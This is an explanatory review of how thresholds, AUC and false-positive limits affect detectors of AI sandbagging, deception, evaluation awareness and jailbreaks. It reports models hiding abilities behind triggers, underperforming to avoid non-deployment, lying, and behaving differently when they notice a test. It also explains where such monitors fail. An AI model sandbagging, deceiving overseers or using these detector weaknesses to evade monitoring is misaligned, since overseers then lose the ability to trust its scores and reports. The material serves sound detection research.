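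To test the trees on each model, Tice and colleagues trained them only on results from other models. Accuracy on the held-out models ranged from 90% to 100%, but one of the perfect scores came from only six results. Three of the models were different sizes of Microsoft's Phi-3, so the training data for each of them included results from two closely related models.

The method can't detect mild sandbagging. If a model could score 75% but deliberately scores 70%, restoring its full performance gives a ratio of only 1.07, which is within the range for honest models. A cutoff of 1.12 can catch such a model only if it lowers its score below about 67%.

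In a more realistic test, researchers didn't tell the language model Mistral Large to underperform. They gave it a note saying that its developers wouldn't deploy a model that scored above 5% in arithmetic. Its accuracy on 30 problems fell to about 67%, while two noisy versions of it solved all 30. But the model stopped underperforming when the researchers removed one phrase about monitoring from the prompt.

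### Two models with the same score

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and two other organizations tested detection methods against people who were trying to defeat them. One team prepared five models, two of which hid abilities unless the prompt contained a secret trigger. Another team had to find those two.

Cedar, one of the sandbagging models, imitated a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. Yew, one of the harmless models, was a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with extra layers that made it look larger without changing what it did. If the imitation is good, Cedar and Yew get similar scores even though only Cedar is hiding ability, and no cutoff on the score can separate them.

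The investigators got both wrong. They read transcripts, tried different prompts and probed the models' internal activity. They concluded that only Cedar was fit to deploy, and they put the chance that Yew was sandbagging at 95%. Overall, they classified one of the five models correctly.

The investigators then tried again, with permission to train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct example raised its scores sharply, which revealed that it was sandbagging. The investigators classified two of the five models correctly. The AUC calculated from their stated probabilities rose from 0.33, which is worse than guessing, to 0.58. Neither AUC is reliable, because each is based on only six pairings of a sandbagging model with a harmless one.

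After the game, Taylor and colleagues found that training on one correct example of the relevant task restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. The same training sometimes improved harmless models too, so a cutoff on the improvement would produce false alarms. Training on examples of a different task didn't work reliably.

They recommend that developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging, whether or not they can detect it. The evaluator can then apply the cutoff to the score after training. This seems like the better use of the method, since a developer can find out what a model can do without knowing whether its earlier low score was deliberate. If training restores all hidden ability, a low score is evidence of inability again, and the low-end cutoff from the four-choice example is unnecessary.

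That is far from certain. Taylor and colleagues caution that full performance may be easier to restore in models trained to respond to a password than in models that sandbag because of their own goals. A model that deliberately resisted the training could still score low afterwards, and the evaluator would have even more reason to trust that score.

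## How well do thresholds work in detectors of deception and test awareness?

A model that hides an ability can behave exactly like one that lacks it, but the two may differ internally. Some researchers therefore build detectors that score a model's internal activity, usually one transcript at a time, to determine whether the model is lying or has noticed that it is in a test. Positive examples for these detectors are much easier to get than dangerous models, because anyone with an open model can instruct it to lie thousands of times. But these lies may not resemble the ones a model would tell without being instructed to.

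### A weighted sum with a cutoff

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of the network represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number in one layer by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ.

The researcher gets the weights from labelled examples. One method subtracts the average activations of the negative examples from those of the positive examples, and another fits a logistic regression. The researcher then usually averages the score over the tokens of a reply and flags the reply if the average is above a cutoff.

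If a layer's activations in both populations follow normal distributions with the same variances and correlations, the log likelihood ratio is a weighted sum of the activations. A probe with the right weights and a single cutoff is then the best rule for that layer. Real activations may not meet these conditions, so a probe can lose information both when it reduces the activations to a weighted sum and when it applies a single cutoff to that sum.

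### Detecting awareness of a test

A model that recognizes a safety test may behave better in it than in real use. Asking the model whether it is being tested would alert it to the test, so Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, examined the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. Their best general probe came from 203 questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?", each paired with the answers yes and no. The probe's weights were the average difference in activations between the two answers.

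They built one such probe for each of the model's 80 layers and kept the one that best separated test prompts from real users' prompts in a single dataset. Its AUC was 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length alone. They then chose the cutoff with the highest Youden's J on that dataset and used it unchanged everywhere else.

At an AUC of 0.816, scores for test prompts and real prompts still overlap a lot. If the scores followed two normal curves of equal width, the best cutoff would correctly flag about 74% of the test prompts and wrongly flag about 26% of the real ones.

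Nguyen and colleagues tested the probe's cutoff on three more benchmarks and two collections of ordinary requests. The probe generalised better than the five trained on other data, but it misclassified some ordinary requests as tests, including maths questions that resembled a benchmark. They also applied it to four datasets that researchers use to study deception.

| Dataset | What the prompts contain | Prompts | Flagged as tests |
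|---|---|---|---|
| AI Liar | A role with a reason to lie, such as a doctor rewarded for selling one treatment | 270 | 37% |
| Roleplaying | A similar scenario, such as a student with a late project | 371 | 81% |
| Sandbagging | An instruction to hide certain skills | 1,000 | 94% |
| Insider Trading | A stock trader reporting on an illegal trade | 1,494 | 100% |

All four datasets are tests, so a perfect detector of tests would flag every prompt. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the short prompts in AI Liar look more realistic to the model. That may be right, but they also noticed that the probe tends to classify shorter prompts as real use, so the cutoff may be wrong for short prompts. Telling these explanations apart would require real users' prompts of the same length and format as each dataset. The 100% is also less impressive than it looks, because all 1,494 prompts describe the same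 scenario.

### Detecting deception

Maximizing J treats the two error rates as equally important, which is a poor choice when false alarms must be rare. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, instead allowed 1% false positives on ordinary replies. They trained a logistic regression on activations from a model given simple facts and an instruction to be honest or dishonest. They reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at this limit. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, notes that deception probes reach AUCs above 0.96 on clean benchmarks.

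In *Did you lie?*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce the 96% detection rate only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The detector averages the token scores in each reply, so the cutoff should be the average that only 1% of ordinary replies exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the ordinary replies and used the score that 1% of those tokens exceed. With the correct cutoff, the detector caught 73.2% of deceptive replies in a set of role-play scenarios, down from 96%.

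This is a large drop for a change that doesn't affect the probe or its AUC. If the scores of ordinary and deceptive replies were normally distributed with equal spread, the drop would mean that the original cutoff wrongly flagged about 12% of ordinary replies, not 1%.

Cooney and colleagues then tested the same type of probe on 13 models that they had trained to lie. One answered as though the user were a woman but denied this assumption when asked. They kept only cases in which the model's written reasoning showed that it had the correct information. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive and true negative rates. The probe's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 when the original models lied on request to 0.52 for the trained models, barely better than guessing, while its AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.75.

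The AUC suggests that the probe still contained some useful information. With two normal curves of equal variance, an AUC of 0.75 would allow a balanced accuracy of 0.68 at the best cutoff. About half of the fall would then come from worse separation and half from the cutoff's position. At exactly 1% false positives, the same curves give a balanced accuracy of only 0.54, so a strict limit on false positives could explain most of the second half, and the cutoff wasn't necessarily misplaced.

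Results were more encouraging when models lied on request. Across 31 models, all four detectors that Cooney and colleagues tested did better on the more capable ones. But models trained to lie seem closer to what a safety detector would have to handle.

### Should researchers report the AUC?

AUC barely depends on what happens at low false positive rates, which is the simplest argument against relying on it. A detector that catches nothing until its false positive rate reaches 1%, and everything after that, has an AUC of 0.99. Anyone who can tolerate at most 1% false positives would find it useless.

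Two detectors with the same AUC can also catch very different shares of deceptive transcripts at the same false positive rate. Suppose one detector scores 20% of deceptive transcripts above every honest one and scores the rest at random, like honest ones. Its AUC is 0.6, and it catches 21% of deceptive transcripts at a 1% false positive rate. Another detector gives all deceptive transcripts slightly higher scores, so that honest and deceptive scores follow two normal curves with equal spread and the AUC is again 0.6. It catches only about 2.5% at the same rate. Carlini and colleagues objected to AUC on similar grounds in their work on membership inference.

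Real detectors have the same problem. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests whether AI agents give misleading reports about their work under pressure. It includes a probe for false claims in transcripts from Google's Gemini models, which uses the activations of a different model that reads the transcripts. The probe's AUC was 0.979, but it caught only 7 of 37 deceptive transcripts at a 1% false positive rate, 21 at 2%, and all 37 at 5%. With so few positives, the true share caught at 1% could be from about 8% to 35%, but even 35% is low for such a high AUC.

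*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) found something similar for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. It tested four detectors, all based on a model's internal activity, on four models and twelve families of attack. AUCs averaged over the families were as high as 0.962, but no detector caught more than 42% of attacks on average at a 1% false positive rate.

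The best argument for AUC is that people often don't know where the cutoff will be. Flores and colleagues recommend it when people rank cases and act on the top ones without knowing how many they can handle. Auditors who read the most suspicious transcripts until they run out of time are in this position. But if they can never read more than 1% of the transcripts, most of the area under the curve is irrelevant to them.

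Flores and colleagues prefer the Brier score when each case is decided separately and the relative weight of false positives and false negatives is uncertain. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). If the probabilities are calibrated, it equals the average loss over all possible relative weights. Flores and colleagues also derive a version that covers only plausible weights, which seems well suited to safety detectors. But a probe's raw score isn't a probability, so the researcher has to convert it first.

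AUC also makes better use of a small sample. The *AgentDecept* AUC compares each of 37 positives with each of 295 negatives, almost 11,000 pairs, while the share caught at 1% false positives depends on a few of the highest-scoring negatives. A low AUC means that the ranking itself is bad, which a new cutoff can't fix.

AUC therefore seems reasonable for choosing between probes at an early stage. But anyone who proposes a detector as an alarm should have at least a rough idea of an acceptable false alarm rate, and should report how much the detector catches at that rate.

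### Most alarms can be false

Suppose one transcript in 1,000 is deceptive, and a detector flags 95% of deceptive transcripts and 1% of honest ones. Out of 100,000 transcripts, it flags 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and 999 of the 99,900 honest ones, so about 9% of the flagged transcripts are deceptive.

| Deceptive transcripts caught | Honest transcripts flagged | Alarms per 100,000 transcripts | Correct alarms |
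|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 5,090 | 2% |
| 95% | 1% | 1,094 | 9% |
| 73% | 1% | 1,072 | 7% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 150 | 33% |

When positives are this rare, reducing false positives raises the share of alarms that are correct far more than catching more positives does. The last detector in the table misses half of the deceptive transcripts, but a third of its alarms are correct.

A detector that finds one deceptive case for every 11 or 12 alarms may be well worth using if someone only has to read the transcripts, but it is much harder to justify if each alarm automatically suspends a user's account.

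It also matters whether the false positive rate is per turn or per transcript. *AgentDecept* set its rate per turn, meaning per step of the agent's work. If each turn has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, an honest transcript with 20 turns has an 18% chance of at least one.

A second classifier can remove many of the false alarms. Suppose 100 of 100,000 transcripts are deceptive, and a probe that needs little compute flags 95% of the deceptive transcripts and 5% of the honest ones. A slower, more accurate classifier then checks only the 5,090 flagged transcripts, about one in 20. If it confirms 90% of the deceptive transcripts it checks and 2% of the honest ones, about 185 alarms remain, and 46% of them are correct.

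The 2% in this calculation may be too low, because the honest transcripts that reach the second classifier aren't typical. The probe has already flagged them by mistake. Many might be fiction about liars, for example, which both classifiers could wrongly flag. If the second classifier flags 20% of these honest transcripts instead, only 8% of the remaining alarms are correct.

The first cutoff should be low because the second stage can't recover anything the first one clears. The *AgentDecept* probe would make a poor alarm at 1% false positives per turn, but it could be a good first stage at 5%, where it flagged all 37 deceptive transcripts. To save more work, the evaluator could flag the highest-scoring transcripts immediately and send only the uncertain ones to the second classifier. This is only safe if the highest scores are the strongest evidence.

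### When a cutoff meets new data

A cutoff keeps its false positive rate only while the score distribution of the negatives stays the same. Suppose honest transcripts have normally distributed scores, and a new topic raises them all by half a standard deviation. A cutoff set for 5% false positives now gives 12.6%, one set for 1% gives 3.4%, and one set for 0.1% gives 0.5%, so the relative increase is larger for stricter cutoffs.

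Tehabsim and colleagues measured this for jailbreak detectors. They set cutoffs that gave a 5% false positive rate on 200 curated harmless prompts, then applied the same cutoffs to harmless prompts from real users. Here are the results for a linear probe.

| Model | AUC | Real users' harmless prompts flagged | Attacks caught after resetting to 5% | Attacks caught after resetting to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
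| Llama-2 | 0.95 | 20% | 71% | 36% |
| Llama-3 | 0.94 | 12% | 68% | 42% |
| Mistral | 0.88 | 17% | 51% | 29% |
| Vicuna | 0.89 | 16% | 40% | 19% |

The probe flagged 12% to 20% of the harmless prompts instead of 5%. A shift of only 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations would explain this. Resetting the cutoff on real users' prompts brought false positives back down, but the probe then caught fewer attacks. On Llama-2, the share of attacks caught fell from 95% to 71%, so part of the detector's apparent success came from flagging too many prompts.

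A cutoff that produces no false alarms in calibration can still produce many on new kinds of task. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) describes a detector based on text similarity, with a cutoff that produced no false alarms on 192 calibration replies from each of two models. If new replies came from the same population, we could be 95% confident that the false positive rate was below about 1.6%. But on new kinds of legitimate task, the same cutoff flagged 7.8% of one model's replies and 35.9% of the other's.

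When the score is an average over tokens, reply length alone can change a cutoff's false positive rate. If token scores are independent, halving the length of a reply increases the standard deviation of its average by a factor of √2. A cutoff with 1% false positives on longer replies then has 5% on the shorter ones, even though the average score hasn't changed. Scores of neighbouring tokens are usually related, so the figure will differ, but an evaluator could reasonably set separate cutoffs for short and long replies.

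One way to limit the damage is to avoid setting a cutoff when the data can't support one. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) compared calibration methods for probes that predict when a robot will fail at a task. On unfamiliar tasks, a method that always returns a cutoff met its false positive target in at most 21% of runs, while one that sometimes returns no cutoff met its targets in 70% to 100%. These targets were loose, from 10% to 50% false positives, and the second method has no theoretical guarantee on unfamiliar tasks.

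Sometimes the shift changes how the scores rank the examples, and then a new cutoff doesn't help. Kumar tested probes on four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model, and their AUCs fell sharply from at least 0.998 when the style of the text changed. Training on varied styles largely fixed this, with average AUCs of about 0.98 even on styles the probes hadn't seen.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found a more serious failure. They asked models factual questions while the models played characters such as a flat-earther. When they compared true and false answers under the same character prompt, the AUC of one of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes was 0.438, slightly worse than guessing. The probe seems to have learned partly whether the model was following instructions. In another test, where the true answer broke a formatting instruction and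 the false one obeyed it, the AUC fell to 0.17.

It is debatable whether a model playing a flat-earther is lying. von Klinski and colleagues count any answer that contradicts the model's default answer as a lie, while Cooney and colleagues warn that role-play may lead a model to adopt the false belief sincerely. The formatting test is harder to dismiss. A new probe by von Klinski and colleagues, trained partly on examples where following instructions meant giving the wrong answer, reached an AUC of 0.976 on the character test and 1 on the formatting test. It may still fail on other differences that nobody has tested.

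### Would a likelihood-ratio rule cope better?

Changing the base rate or the weight given to each kind of error changes only the constant in a likelihood-ratio rule. If the score distributions change, a rule with several cutoffs can do better or worse than a single threshold.

The earlier interval around a score of 35, which beats a threshold at 1% false positives, shows both possibilities. If the negatives' mean falls from 55 to 50, the threshold's false positive rate rises to 3.4% but the interval's only to 2.4%, because the interval covers few scores. If instead the positives' mean falls from 40 to 30, the threshold catches 64% of them and the interval still only 9%. A threshold catches more positives as their scores become more extreme, but an interval can miss them because their scores fall below it.

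In Tehabsim and colleagues' data, flagging an interval of scores would have helped detect one family of attacks, which append a specially chosen string of characters to a harmful request. On Llama-2, a detector called MTK, which flags prompts with unusual patterns of activations, caught 11% of these attacks at a false positive rate of 5.4%. With a slightly lower cutoff, it caught all of them at a false positive rate of 7.6%. So 89% of the attacks but only 2.2% of the harmless prompts scored between the two cutoffs. Flagging only those prompts would have caught about eight times as many attacks as the higher cutoff, with less than half the false alarms.

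An evaluator should be cautious about adopting such a rule, however. The 500 attacks all used the same request with different strings, which may be why their scores were so close together, and 2.2% of the harmless prompts is only 11 prompts. The interval would also miss other kinds of attacks that score higher. And it could be as unstable as a single threshold. MTK compares each prompt with a bank of reference prompts, and when the researchers redrew that bank on another model, the share of these attacks that a single threshold caught ranged from 0% to 100%.

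There is little direct evidence on which type of rule a shift harms more. MTK resembles a likelihood-ratio rule with two cutoffs, because it can flag a prompt for deviating from the usual pattern in either direction. With cutoffs from the curated prompts, MTK flagged 12% to 27% of real users' harmless prompts, while the linear probe flagged 12% to 20%. MTK did worse than the probe on three of the four models. But on a second collection of real users' prompts, it did slightly better on Llama-2, flagging 20% against the probe's 23%.

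A single threshold is easier to update when conditions change. The evaluator can restore a limit on false positives using only recent harmless transcripts, which are usually easy to collect. Recomputing the best interval also requires recent examples of deception or attack, which may not be available until the detector has already missed them.
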